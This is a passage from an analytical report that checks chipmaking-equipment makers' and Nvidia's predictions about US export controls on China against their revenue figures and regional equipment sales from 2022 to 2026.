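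KLA published China's share of its revenue each quarter, which allows an independent check on the size of the loss. Chinese revenue fell from about $840 million in the quarter to September 2022 (31% of $2.72 billion) to about $630 million in the quarter to March 2023 (26% of $2.43 billion). The decline of roughly $210 million is within the quarterly range of $150 million to $225 million implied by KLA's estimate. Revenue from everywhere else fell by only about 4%. The match may be partly luck, because quarterly sales of expensive machines fluctuate and weak demand for memory chips also reduced sales in China. It still suggests that KLA estimated the size of its restricted business about right.

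KLA forecast total revenue of about $2.8 billion for the December quarter, after subtracting $100 million for the controls. The later accounts imply that actual revenue was about $2.96 billion, around the top of its forecast range.

By the spring KLA had reason to think the estimate was too high. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2023) of 26 April says the US government had clarified the October rules and the company "can now resume some shipments that we had previously excluded". KLA had evidently stopped some sales that the rules allowed. Resuming those sales reduces the gross loss, whatever other customers did. Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive, said the clarification had been hard to get and chipmakers with factories in China were still seeking their own, according to Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls*. Part of the early damage came from uncertainty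 about the rules, which supports the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that they were ambiguous.

The same letter reported more investment than KLA had expected from makers of mature chips around the world, "including in China". These sales offset the gross loss but do not reduce it. KLA had said in October that a meaningful part of its Chinese business already came from mature-chip factories, which the rules mostly did not restrict.

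### Applied's accounts after 2022

Applied's fiscal 2023 began three weeks after the controls did, so it nearly matches their first year. The figures below for fiscal 2024 and 2025 come from Applied Materials (2025), earlier totals from edgar.tools' *APPLIED MATERIALS INC /DE*, and Chinese revenue in 2022 from Bullfincher's *Applied Materials's Revenue by Region*. Boursorama's *Un BPA presque doublé pour Applied Materials au 4e trimestre* gives the totals for fiscal 2026, and The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026) gives the latest Chinese figure.

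| Applied Materials, fiscal year | Total revenue ($bn) | From China ($bn) | China's share | From elsewhere ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 28% | 18.5 |
| 2023 | 26.5 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 10.1 | 37% | 17.1 |
| 2025 | 28.4 | 8.5 | 30% | 19.8 |
| 2026 | 34.5 | – | – | – |
| 2026, last quarter only | 10.4 | 2.6 | 25% | 7.8 |

Applied's total revenue rose by 3% in the year for which it had forecast losing up to $2.5 billion in revenue. That alone does not refute the forecast. If Applied lost the full $2.5 billion and replaced none of it, its revenue would otherwise have been $29 billion, 12% or 13% more than the year before. Its revenue had grown by 12% in fiscal 2022, so that growth rate is not absurd. But Applied expected spending on chipmaking equipment to fall in 2023, and KLA expected it to fall by about a fifth.

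Applied's order book is also evidence against a net loss of that size. In November 2022 the company had $19 billion of unfilled orders, nearly nine months' revenue, and could not get enough parts to meet demand for several important products. For products limited by parts, not building a machine for Yangtze Memory freed parts for another customer's machine. This would not have worked for every product, because deposition and etching tools need different parts, and a backlog of orders for one would not make up for lost sales of the other.

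In fiscal 2024, Applied's revenue from China was $2.9 billion higher than in 2022, while its revenue from the rest of the world was about $1.5 billion lower. China therefore accounted for all of the company's growth over those two years. Applied became more dependent on China under the controls, although the industry had warned that the market there would shrink and then disappear.

Some of the new buyers may have been existing customers. Dickerson had said that the loss would depend partly on how the affected companies refocused their investments, and a chipmaker that could no longer equip an advanced factory could spend the money on one for mature chips. Regional revenue also counts machines by where they go, so it includes sales to foreign companies' factories in China. Neither point changes the result for Applied's accounts, but the first is relevant to whether the gap was filled by chance,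 since some of the demand for mature-chip equipment may have existed only because of the controls. Total equipment sales to China help to test this possibility.

In November 2024, two years after KLA's estimate, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party objected in its *Letter to KLA* (2024) that American, Japanese and Dutch equipment exports were making the world more dependent on Chinese chip factories. The committee wanted tighter controls because sales to China were so high.

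The toolmakers can fairly answer that they never forecast a fall in total revenue, and that their sales to mature factories do not show what they would also have earned from advanced ones. Applied earned $10.1 billion from China in 2024 and might have earned $12 billion or more with the restricted business included. This argument is strongest for products Applied could have made in larger numbers, and weakest for products in short supply and for any mature factory that a Chinese company built in place of an advanced one.

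Replacing lost customers can also reduce profit if the new ones pay less. Lam said it had lost some very profitable business in China, and forecast a gross margin of 44.5% for the following quarter, down from 46%. Applied expected the controls to reduce its margin by up to one percentage point, but its gross margin was about 46.7% in fiscal 2023, much the same as the year before, and reached 48.7% in fiscal 2025. Applied was raising prices over this period, so the controls may still have reduced its margin by the expected amount, with other improvements offsetting the loss.

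### The memory slump of 2023

Sales of chipmaking equipment fell in early 2023 mainly because people had bought fewer phones and computers than manufacturers expected. Memory makers were left with unsold stock, so they cut production and put off buying tools. Export controls had little to do with the decline. KLA's January *Letter to Shareholders* (2023) attributes the year's lower spending to this weak demand and excess stock.

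In its April letter, KLA forecast that world spending on equipment would fall from about $95 billion in 2022 to $75 billion in 2023, with memory makers spending 35% to 40% less and other chipmakers about 10% less. Those percentages imply that memory makers accounted for roughly $14 billion of the $20 billion decline. The slump also showed in KLA's own sales, as memory makers' share of revenue from its main line of inspection systems dropped from 37% in the September quarter to 14% in the March quarter.

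Lam was more exposed to cuts in memory makers' spending than its rivals were. In the quarter to September 2022, its revenue from new systems was about $3.2 billion, and 52% of that came from memory makers, mostly for flash. At that rate, they would have bought about $6.7 billion of systems in a year. If they had cut their orders from Lam by the 35% to 40% that KLA expected for the industry, Lam would have lost between $2.3 billion and $2.7 billion in revenue, about as much as it expected to lose from the controls.

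The $2.5 billion fall in Lam's revenue in 2023 could therefore be blamed on either the memory slump or the export controls. Adding the two losses together would also be wrong, because both include orders lost from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker under restriction. Without the controls, it might have kept buying because Beijing wanted a domestic memory industry, or it might have cut its orders like its competitors. Lam assumed in its estimate that Yangtze Memory would have bought more.

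Lam's deferred revenue further complicates the comparison. In September 2022 the company held $2.8 billion in payments that it could not yet count as sales, for instance because a machine had shipped with parts missing. The normal level was between $500 million and $1 billion. As the missing parts arrived, Lam could record up to about $2 billion of sales from earlier orders, which would soften any fall in 2023 revenue, whether from the slump or the controls. For all these reasons, Lam's total revenue for 2023 is a poor test of its forecast. Its sales to the restricted customers would be a good test, but toolmakers do not usually report sales by customer.

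Lam attributed most of the industry's decline to causes other than the export controls. In October 2022 it forecast that world spending on equipment would fall by more than 20% from a little over $90 billion, with memory responsible for a large part of the drop. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether Lam would have forecast $75 billion or $80 billion without the controls, instead of roughly $70 billion. Lam answered "a little bit higher". The three American companies' estimates of lost sales, before any mitigation, add up to between $5.1 billion and $5.9 billion. Even if other sales had replaced none of that, the loss would have been less than a third of the forecast decline.

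The timing of the recovery also suggests that export controls were not the main cause of the slump. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2024), covering the quarter to December 2023, reports that many customers saw demand improving, even though Washington had tightened its controls two months before the quarter ended.

### The later rules and the fall in 2025

Applied's results for fiscal 2025 support the industry's case more strongly. The year ran from late October 2024 to 26 October 2025, so it included the equipment rules of December 2024 and the first weeks of the rule on majority-owned affiliates. Applied's Chinese revenue fell by $1.6 billion, or 16%. According to AllMind's *AMAT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Dickerson told investors that several rule changes had reduced the part of the Chinese market open to the company, and that trade restrictions and an unfavourable mix of demand had held back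 its growth.

Applied gave China's share of the year's revenue as 28% on that call and 30% in its results. The lower figure covers only chipmaking systems and services. The difference is about $900 million, close to Applied's whole revenue from machines that make display screens. Most of those machines probably went to China. The chipmaking controls were not aimed at them, so the 30% figure slightly overstates the business at risk.

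According to a summary in BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Materials, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, the restrictions limited tool sales for mature chips as well as for DRAM and flash memory. If so, the newer rules had begun to affect the kind of customer whose purchases had made up for the losses of 2022. That would be a serious change, since the earlier recovery depended on Washington not restricting sales to those factories.

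Applied's total revenue still rose by 4%, because sales outside China grew by $2.8 billion. Sales in Taiwan alone grew by that much, and growth in South Korea offset declines in the United States and Europe. Machines seem to have been less scarce than in 2023, when other customers took the ones that Chinese companies could not have. Applied's inventories grew by 9% during the year, and in the final quarter it took a $181 million charge for cutting its workforce. It could probably have supplied both Taiwan and China, so more of the lost Chinese revenue is likely to have been a net loss than in 2023.

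If Applied's Chinese revenue had stayed at its 2024 level and its other sales had been the same, total revenue would have grown by 10% instead of 4%. The controls probably account for less than that difference, because Chinese customers had bought far more in 2024 than in 2022 and might have slowed down anyway, and because Applied also cited the mix of demand without saying how much it contributed to the weak growth. Even after the fall, the company earned about $1.3 billion more in China than in the last year before the 2022 controls took hold.

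By 2026 demand exceeded supply again. Applied Materials (2026) reported record revenue of $9.12 billion for the quarter to July, and revenue rose to $10.41 billion the next quarter. Revenue for the fiscal year rose 21%. Chipmakers were expanding to meet orders for AI chips and the memory they use, and Dickerson said in November that customers wanted tools delivered sooner.

Revenue from China in the last quarter was $2.64 billion, about 35% more than a year earlier, but China's share of revenue fell from 29% to 25% because sales elsewhere grew faster. At that rate, a full year's revenue from China would exceed even the 2024 total. A falling share for China is weak evidence that toolmakers are losing sales there.

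This recovery happened while the affiliates rule was suspended. The rule had applied for only a few weeks, too briefly for annual accounts to show what it would cost, so warnings about its effect cannot yet be judged. If the rule returns in January 2027, Applied will probably be able to sell many of the affected machines to other customers, provided its order book is still as full as it was in November.

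## Record equipment sales to China and what they show

Applied's growth in China was part of a wider boom. By 2024 factories in China were buying more than two-fifths of the chipmaking equipment sold worldwide, up from about a quarter in 2022. Some people take this as proof that the toolmakers' warnings were wrong. Others reply that Chinese chipmakers were buying machines before Washington could stop them, and using them to build an industry that would later not need foreign suppliers.

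### Sales by region since 2022

SEMI, the equipment makers' trade body, compiles regional sales figures with its Japanese counterpart, SEAJ. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from SEMI (2024), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from SEAJ (2026). The half-year figures add SEAJ's numbers for January to March to SEMI's numbers for April to June, as reported in *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증* (박, 2026). China's 2022 total is calculated from its 2023 total and its 29% growth that year.

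| Period | World ($bn) | China ($bn) | China's share | Everywhere else ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107.6 | 28.4 | 26% | 79.2 |
| 2023 | 106.3 | 36.6 | 34% | 69.7 |
| 2024 | 117.1 | 49.6 | 42% | 67.6 |
| 2025 | 135.1 | 49.3 | 37% | 85.8 |
| First half of 2026 | 77.1 | 22.9 | 30% | 54.2 |

China has been the largest market for chipmaking equipment since 2020. Its purchases rose by 75% between 2022 and 2024, while the rest of the world's fell by 15%. China's share was 46% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Asia Economy's *SEMI "Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY... China Share 46%"*. Its share has since fallen because other regions bought more. In 2025, Taiwan's purchases rose by 90% and South Korea's by 26%, mostly for AI chips and the memory they use, while China's barely changed.

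KLA and Lam had forecast that world spending on equipment would fall by a fifth or more in 2023. Sales outside China fell 12%, but China bought $8 billion more than the year before, so the world total fell only 1.3%. SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha, called the result "better than anticipated by most industry followers." The toolmakers had misjudged how much China would buy in the same months that they were estimating what the new rules would cost them there.

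SEMI then predicted several times that the Chinese boom would end. In December 2024 SEMI (2024) forecast that China's purchases would fall in 2025, after three years of heavy investment. They did fall, but only by 0.5%, or about $240 million. A year later SEMI (2025) expected sales to China to decline gradually from 2026. By July SEMI (2026) was forecasting only that growth would "moderate", and in the first half of 2026 China bought about 6% more than a year earlier. These forecasts draw on information from the largest equipment suppliers, who evidently thought that China could not keep buying at that rate, but so far it has.

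### What the figures count

The series records billings, the amounts toolmakers invoice. Like Applied's regional figures, it counts machines by where they go, so China's total should include sales to foreign companies' factories there. The published figures don't show those sales separately, but they probably explain little of the recent record, since SEMI (2026) attributed China's spending in 2025 to domestic chipmakers.

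It is unclear how fully the series covers Chinese toolmakers. More than 95 equipment companies report monthly sales through SEMI or SEAJ, but the releases do not list them. If large Chinese suppliers such as Naura and AMEC are missing, China bought more equipment and depended less on foreign machines than the table suggests.

The series also doesn't break down sales by the seller's home country. Customs records don't show this either, because they record where a machine was built. Direct shipments of tools from the United States to China fell by 34% in 2025, to roughly $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, which draws on an analysis by Nikkei Asia. Yet Applied, Lam and KLA together booked about $19 billion of Chinese revenue in their 2025 fiscal years. All three have built large factories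 in Singapore or Malaysia, and China imported $9.1 billion of equipment from those two countries in 2025. It would therefore be badly misleading for a lobbyist to cite the customs figure as evidence that American toolmakers had almost lost China.

### Why China bought so much

Most equipment sales to China stayed legal under the October 2022 rules, which covered factories for advanced chips. *Select U.S. and allied semiconductor policies*, an analysis of China's equipment imports, noted that sellers could still export most equipment, including tools for mature chips. Chinese chipmakers bought a lot of it. ASML sold most of its "dry" lithography systems, an older type of machine for printing circuit patterns, to China in both 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025). Factories use these machines to make power-management chips,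 sensors and chips for electric cars.

If the exemption for mature chips explains the record sales, those sales should continue for as long as Washington keeps the exemption and Chinese factories want more capacity. But in that case, the sales are weak evidence of what broader controls would do. This partly defends the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning against "overly broad" rules, because the rules of 2022 and 2023 were not broad for most kinds of equipment.

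Chinese chipmakers also bought equipment because they feared further restrictions. The best evidence is their purchases of immersion scanners, ASML machines that print finer patterns by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. Chipmakers can use these scanners to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times, without the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML is barred from selling to China. This method takes longer and wastes more wafers. CTS, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese chipmakers had acquired about 343 immersion scanners by early 2026, including 270 of the NXT:1980i model. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% from early 2024 to early 2026, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian account of the think tank's report.

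CTS considers the fleet far larger than China's current need for 7-nanometre chips. It estimates that one NXT:1980i, with the right supporting machines, could produce more than 100,000 AI chips a year comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910C. But chipmakers also use immersion scanners for older products such as 28-nanometre chips, and would have bought some of the machines for those anyway, so the apparent stockpiling is smaller than this comparison suggests.

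The timing is ambiguous too. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the more advanced immersion models in 2023, but let ASML ship the NXT:1980i to China without one until September 2024, according to *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026). China took about 90 of these machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, although a rush to beat the deadline should have ended once it passed. Either the Dutch government approved most applications and buyers feared a stricter rule later, or many of the machines met ordinary demand.

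A company that buys equipment early will buy less later, and China's total spending gives a rough test of whether that has happened. China bought $28.4 billion of equipment in 2022. At that rate it would have spent about $85 billion over the next three years, but it spent $135 billion. If the extra $50 billion was all early buying, China's purchases should now be well below the 2022 level and stay there for years. In the first half of 2026 they ran at an annual rate of $46 billion. Early buying can therefore explain only part of the boom, unless fear of the next rule has kept Chinese companies buying ahead for more than three years. That is possible, since Congress is still considering the MATCH Act, which would further restrict sales of immersion scanners to China.

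The Chinese state also paid for new factories. SEMI (2025) attributed the 35% rise in China's purchases in 2024 to "aggressive capacity expansion and government-backed initiatives" to increase domestic chip production. Beijing had wanted this since Made in China 2025, so it would have paid for some of these factories without any controls. The controls probably made it more determined. If so, they created some of the demand that toolmakers met. State money can keep orders high even when the factories earn little. It also makes future sales insecure, because a government that pays for factories to become self-sufficient will eventually want them to buy Chinese machines.

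American, Dutch and Japanese export rules differed. The House committee's investigators found that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022, and the five sellers broke no law, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. These purchases made up nearly 39% of the sellers' combined sales, PYMNTS reported. Some of the money came from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted companies as Washington tightened its rules on American exports, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*.

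Allied governments often have no equivalent of the Entity List, and they lack the US rule that extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that they can generally still restrict advanced chip equipment, so the gaps in their controls partly reflect a lack of political will. US controls had gaps too. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the US put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 under a lenient licensing policy, then granted licences to sell it equipment. The US also barred sales of some advanced tools only to named Chinese companies, so any other buyer in China could get them.

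Differences between national rules affect which companies make a sale more than whether China gets the machine. If the Netherlands and Japan adopted the American restrictions in full, total sales to China would fall. If the United States tightened its rules alone, total sales might hardly change while American companies' share shrank, as the toolmakers had warned.

### Who supplied the machines

The warnings about rivals were mostly vague. SEMI had predicted in 2020 that the Huawei rules would erode its members' customer base. When the October 2023 rules came out, SEMI (2023) mentioned "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep evaluating the consequences. A few days earlier, ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) had argued that controls would hurt American and allied companies and make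 China self-sufficient sooner. ITIF was writing mainly about controls on chips, and it treated separately the few kinds of chipmaking equipment that China could get nowhere else.

ASML's executives have been blunter. Martin van den Brink, its longtime head of technology, warned that blocking sales would only strengthen China's resolve to innovate, and that China could become ASML's strongest competitor within five years, according to 鉅亨網's *中國穩居ASML最大市場 自主化鏈條加速成形*. In October 2026 the finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times carried his remark, citing Reuters, in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Both men spoke for a company that wanted to keep selling to China, but their warnings could still be right.

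The Diplomat (2023) reported in January that some companies expected the American controls to stop being useful within a year and a half if allies did not take part, because foreign competitors would build supply chains free of American parts. The Netherlands and Japan did take part that year, so the prediction cannot be judged.

No public series breaks down China's equipment purchases by supplier nationality, but company accounts allow an estimate. Applied's revenue from China was $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022. Just before the October 2022 rules, Lam and KLA were selling there at annual rates of about $6 billion and $3.4 billion. The total for these three American companies is $16.7 billion, which is probably a little high because the Lam and KLA figures multiply one good quarter by four. The House committee's figures imply a 2022 total of about $22.9 billion for the five large toolmakers,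 which leaves about $6.2 billion for ASML and Tokyo Electron. For 2024, the same method uses Applied's accounts for fiscal 2024 and those of Lam and KLA for the year to June 2025.

| Suppliers | Sales in China, 2022 ($bn) | Share | Sales in China, 2024 ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, Lam and KLA | 16.7 | 59% | 20.3 | 41% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 6.2 | 22% | 17.7 | 36% |
| All others, including Chinese toolmakers | 5.5 | 19% | 11.6 | 23% |

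The shares are approximate because they compare company revenue, which includes spare parts and service, with SEMI's totals, and the accounting years differ. These errors are similar in both years and too small to explain the change. American toolmakers' sales in China rose by about a fifth in two years, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron nearly tripled.

Much of that shift involved lithography machines, which ASML sells and American companies do not make. ASML's immersion scanners cost about $73 million each, based on the $13 billion China spent on roughly 179 of them in two years. If ASML shipped about as many worldwide in 2022 as in 2024, China took about 33 in 2022 and 90 in 2024. Without these scanners, the American share still falls from about 64% to 47%. Export controls directly account for some of that drop. Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, said US restrictions had cumulatively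 closed off the equivalent of roughly 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024, and more than twice that in fiscal 2025. If Lam and KLA faced the same limits, the restrictions explain about 5 of the 17 points. Either American companies lost the other 12 or so points in sales they could have competed for, or the 2022 figure is too high.

In fiscal 2025 the three American companies' combined revenue from China slipped to about $18.8 billion, or 38% of China's equipment purchases. ASML's system sales there were a little over €8 billion, nearly a fifth of the purchases. Four Chinese suppliers, Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research, together had revenue of about $8.5 billion, assuming Naura and Piotech kept up the pace of their first nine months. That would be at most 17% of China's purchases, because Naura also sells to other industries. That leaves about a quarter for Tokyo Electron, the other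 Japanese makers and everyone else.

Chinese toolmakers started from very little. Naura's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. Their growth in 2025 alone is more telling, because China's total equipment purchases were flat that year. AMEC's revenue grew by 37% and Piotech's nearly doubled over nine months, while Applied's sales in China fell by 16%. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese suppliers were undercutting each other for work at factories that foreign companies used to serve. The suppliers' profit margins shrank as a result. This looks like the displacement the industry had predicted, although on a modest scale so far.

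China has replaced foreign machines fastest in etching and deposition, where Applied and Lam earn much of their money, and more slowly in lithography. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts in July 2026 saw no danger to ASML's dominance from China's own scanners unless the United States stepped in.

### Two readings of the record

People who think the record refutes the warnings point mainly to American toolmakers' sales in China, which were higher in 2025 than in 2022, after three years of tightening controls. The industry had said that customers would look elsewhere, but they bought more. The increase refutes the simple claim that sales would fall when applied to total sales to China, but not when applied to sales to the restricted factories.

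The record sales are weaker evidence against the claim that American companies would lose China. Their sales there grew by about 12% while the market grew by 74%. Had they kept their estimated 59% share, they would have sold about $29 billion of equipment in China in 2025, about $10 billion more than they did. That difference is an upper limit on the sales they lost to the controls that year, because it doesn't account for scanners' growing share of China's purchases, and some of the demand might not have existed without the controls. Beijing's support for Chinese suppliers would also have taken some of the business even without them.

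The opposing argument is that China used its record purchases to become independent. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad American controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using any American equipment, because buyers no longer trusted the supply. High sales are compatible with this, because a new factory needs hundreds of machines, and a Chinese company that can buy foreign scanners can install Chinese etching and deposition tools beside them. Its engineers then help the local supplier improve those tools. Piotech was bearing high costs in 2025 for products that customers were still testing, and Yangtze Memory has begun to replace some imported machines with domestic ones, 鉅亨網 reported. By selling to Chinese factories, foreign toolmakers may have created customers for their future competitors.

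But if every fall in sales confirms design-out and every rise shows China preparing for it, no sales figure could count against the prediction. Testing it requires evidence on which the two sides would expect different results, and some should appear within a few years.

Sales of parts and service would show whether Chinese factories are using their machines, because equipment in storage needs much less maintenance than a scanner that runs day and night. If toolmakers' service revenue from China keeps pace with the number of machines delivered, most of the purchases met real demand. If it lags far behind, chipmakers were stockpiling, and new orders should drop once they feel safe or decide they have enough.

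Comparing American and Japanese companies would help separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese industrial policy. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied and Lam in etching and deposition. If Chinese factories drop American tools and keep buying Japanese ones, they probably distrust Washington. If both lose sales to Naura and AMEC at the same rate, Beijing's wish for domestic suppliers is the more likely cause, and American companies would have lost that business even without the controls. The comparison should cover only tools that both countries allow their companies to sell.

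China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expected about 20% for the full year. At that share, its sales to China will fall in 2026 unless its total revenue rises by about two-thirds. A fall would fit the view that Chinese chipmakers had bought scanners before they needed them. But China's total equipment purchases kept rising, as did Applied's Chinese revenue, so early buying seems to have been concentrated in lithography. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that factory construction in China would support demand in 2027 and beyond.

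A sharper test may come in January 2027, when the suspension of the rule on majority-owned affiliates is due to end. If Chinese buyers fear the rule's return, they would rush to take delivery of American machines in the last months of 2026. American toolmakers would then report a steep drop in sales to China for the first half of 2027, while Japanese companies, to which the rule applies less directly, would see a smaller drop.

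## Nvidia's warnings against its accounts

Nvidia, like the toolmakers, told investors what it expected export controls to cost. In 2022 and 2023 its executives estimated the sales at risk in one quarter, predicted no serious harm in the near term and warned of permanent harm later. Its annual revenue then rose eightfold in four years. That growth makes the near-term forecast easy to test, but it also obscures much of what Nvidia lost in China.

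### The predictions of 2022 and 2023

Nvidia warned that it could lose $400 million of Chinese sales in the quarter to October 2022, when its best accelerators first needed an export licence. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quotes the filing, in which Nvidia said it would lose the sales if customers did not want its alternative products, or if the US government refused licences to important customers or took too long to grant them. The amount was about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter.

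Nvidia's revenue for that quarter was close to its original forecast of $5.9 billion, judging by the growth rate Nvidia (2023) reported for the following quarter. The accounts do not show how much of the $400 million Nvidia lost, so nobody can score the figure exactly, but any loss was small enough for other sales to cover.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, was blunter in a May 2023 interview with the Financial Times, warning of "enormous damage to American companies" if they could not trade with China, according to Fortune (2023). He also argued, according to the Chinese news site ijiwei, that without China the American technology industry might need a third less manufacturing capacity. In that case, he said, "we will be swimming in fabs" (chip factories) and nobody would need the ones Washington was subsidising.

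His warning cannot yet be judged, because it assumed that American companies would lose the whole Chinese market, and they have not. So far Nvidia has been short of manufacturing capacity. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to its filings and Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, made the most precise forecast on 28 June 2023, while officials were drafting the rules issued that October. She said Nvidia expected no immediate material impact from tighter rules, but that over the long term a ban on selling its data-centre chips to China would mean "a permanent loss of opportunities for the U.S. industry" (Reuters, *Nvidia sees permanent loss of opportunities from China export curbs*, 2023).

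She repeated both halves in August and attributed the first to the strength of worldwide demand, according to Butts in *Nvidia sees ‘permanent loss’ of business opportunity*. The second half no longer included her June prediction of an "impact on our future business and financial results". She spoke only of losing the chance to compete and lead in China, which is much harder to test against company accounts.

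People often quote Kress's warning of a permanent loss without her forecast of no immediate impact. Reuters and the South China Morning Post, which published Butts's article, both put the loss in their headlines and the forecast only in the text. A reader who saw only the headlines might take Nvidia's growth over the next year as proof that Kress was wrong, even though she had expected sales to hold up.

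### What Nvidia counts as a Chinese sale

In the table below, the figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), those for the first half of fiscal 2027 from Nvidia (2026), and those for the latest quarter from Nvidia's results of 17 November. Data-centre revenue for fiscal 2023 is calculated from the growth rate in Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. Revenue billed to China comes from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, except the 2022 figure, which is calculated from the 26% share that PaySpace Magazine reported.

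| Nvidia, fiscal year | Total revenue ($bn) | Data-centre revenue ($bn) | China, by billing address ($bn) | China, by customer's headquarters ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 27 | – | 7 | – |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 5.8 | – |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 47.5 | – | 12.3 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 115.2 | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 193.7 | – | 19.7 |
| 2027, first half | 177.8 | 164.3 | – | 12.4 |
| 2027, third quarter | 115.8 | 107.6 | – | – |

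There are two columns for China because Nvidia changed its method in the quarter to October 2025. Until then it assigned each sale to the place it sent the bill. It now uses the location of the customer's headquarters, and it has recalculated earlier years to match. For fiscal 2025, the new method gives $7.9 billion more Chinese revenue than the old one, so comparing an old figure with a new one gives the wrong trend.

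Neither method shows where the chips end up. Under the old one, Singapore looked like a huge market, with customers billed there accounting for $10.1 billion of sales in the quarter to July 2025. But Nvidia said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere" (Fortune, 2025). It added that US-based customers had bought 99% of the restricted data-centre chips it billed to Singapore.

The new method has the opposite weakness, because it counts the direct buyer, who may be a server maker. Nvidia records Chinese revenue when a Chinese company buys accelerators and installs them in servers for Europe, and Taiwanese revenue when a Chinese internet company buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. Nvidia estimates that American and European users accounted for 76% of its data-centre sales to Taiwanese companies in fiscal 2026, which leaves 24% for users elsewhere.

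In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from companies headquartered in China was $7.9 billion, almost double the year before, but licensed H200 chips made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion cannot all have been chips for games, personal computers and cars, because Nvidia sold only $7.2 billion of those worldwide. Much of it must have been data-centre equipment that needed no licence for China or went to sites outside China. Figures based on customers' headquarters therefore understate how much of the market inside China Nvidia has lost.

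Kress's statements about data-centre sales are a better guide to the effect of the October 2023 rules. China provided about 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Continues to Warn Against Stronger China Chip Controls*. China's share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" by the quarter to January 2024, the first full quarter under the new rules (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*).

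### Why growth hid the loss

Nvidia's total data-centre revenue rose from roughly $10 billion to $18 billion between those two quarters. China's share of each total implies that sales there fell from $2–2.5 billion to about $0.9 billion. If Chinese customers had kept their earlier share, they would have bought about $4 billion of equipment in the later quarter, so the gross loss in sales that quarter was around $3 billion, even though total revenue rose.

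The net loss was probably far smaller, because other customers wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could supply. In an invented example, Nvidia can get 1,000 accelerators made in a quarter and sells them for $30,000 each. Chinese customers order 250 and other customers order 1,000. Without controls, Nvidia ships 250 to China and 750 elsewhere, for $30 million in revenue. Under a ban, it ships all 1,000 elsewhere for the same revenue, so its gross loss is the $7.5 million in Chinese sales and its net loss is zero.

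If the other customers had ordered only 850, Nvidia would have sold 850 chips under the ban and earned $25.5 million. The gross loss would still be $7.5 million, but the net loss would be $4.5 million.

Supply seems to have stayed short for most of the period. Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and the company still reported supply constraints in mid-2026. But a shortage may only postpone a loss. An American customer who gets 250 chips early because China cannot have them may order 250 fewer later. The loss then appears when supply catches up with demand, which could take longer if demand keeps growing fast enough.

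The example also assumes that the other customers want the same chips. Nvidia could make an H100 for an American buyer in place of an H800 for a Chinese one, so it did not waste production capacity. Switching to other buyers was much harder once it had built large stocks of a chip designed for China.

### The H20

Customers who could buy Nvidia's better accelerators had little reason to want the H20. On 14 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the new licence requirement for the chip would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could not sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

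The charge came to $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia's annual report. That was about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge, Nvidia (2025) reported. Washington granted licences in August to sell H20s to China, but sales under them brought in only about $60 million.

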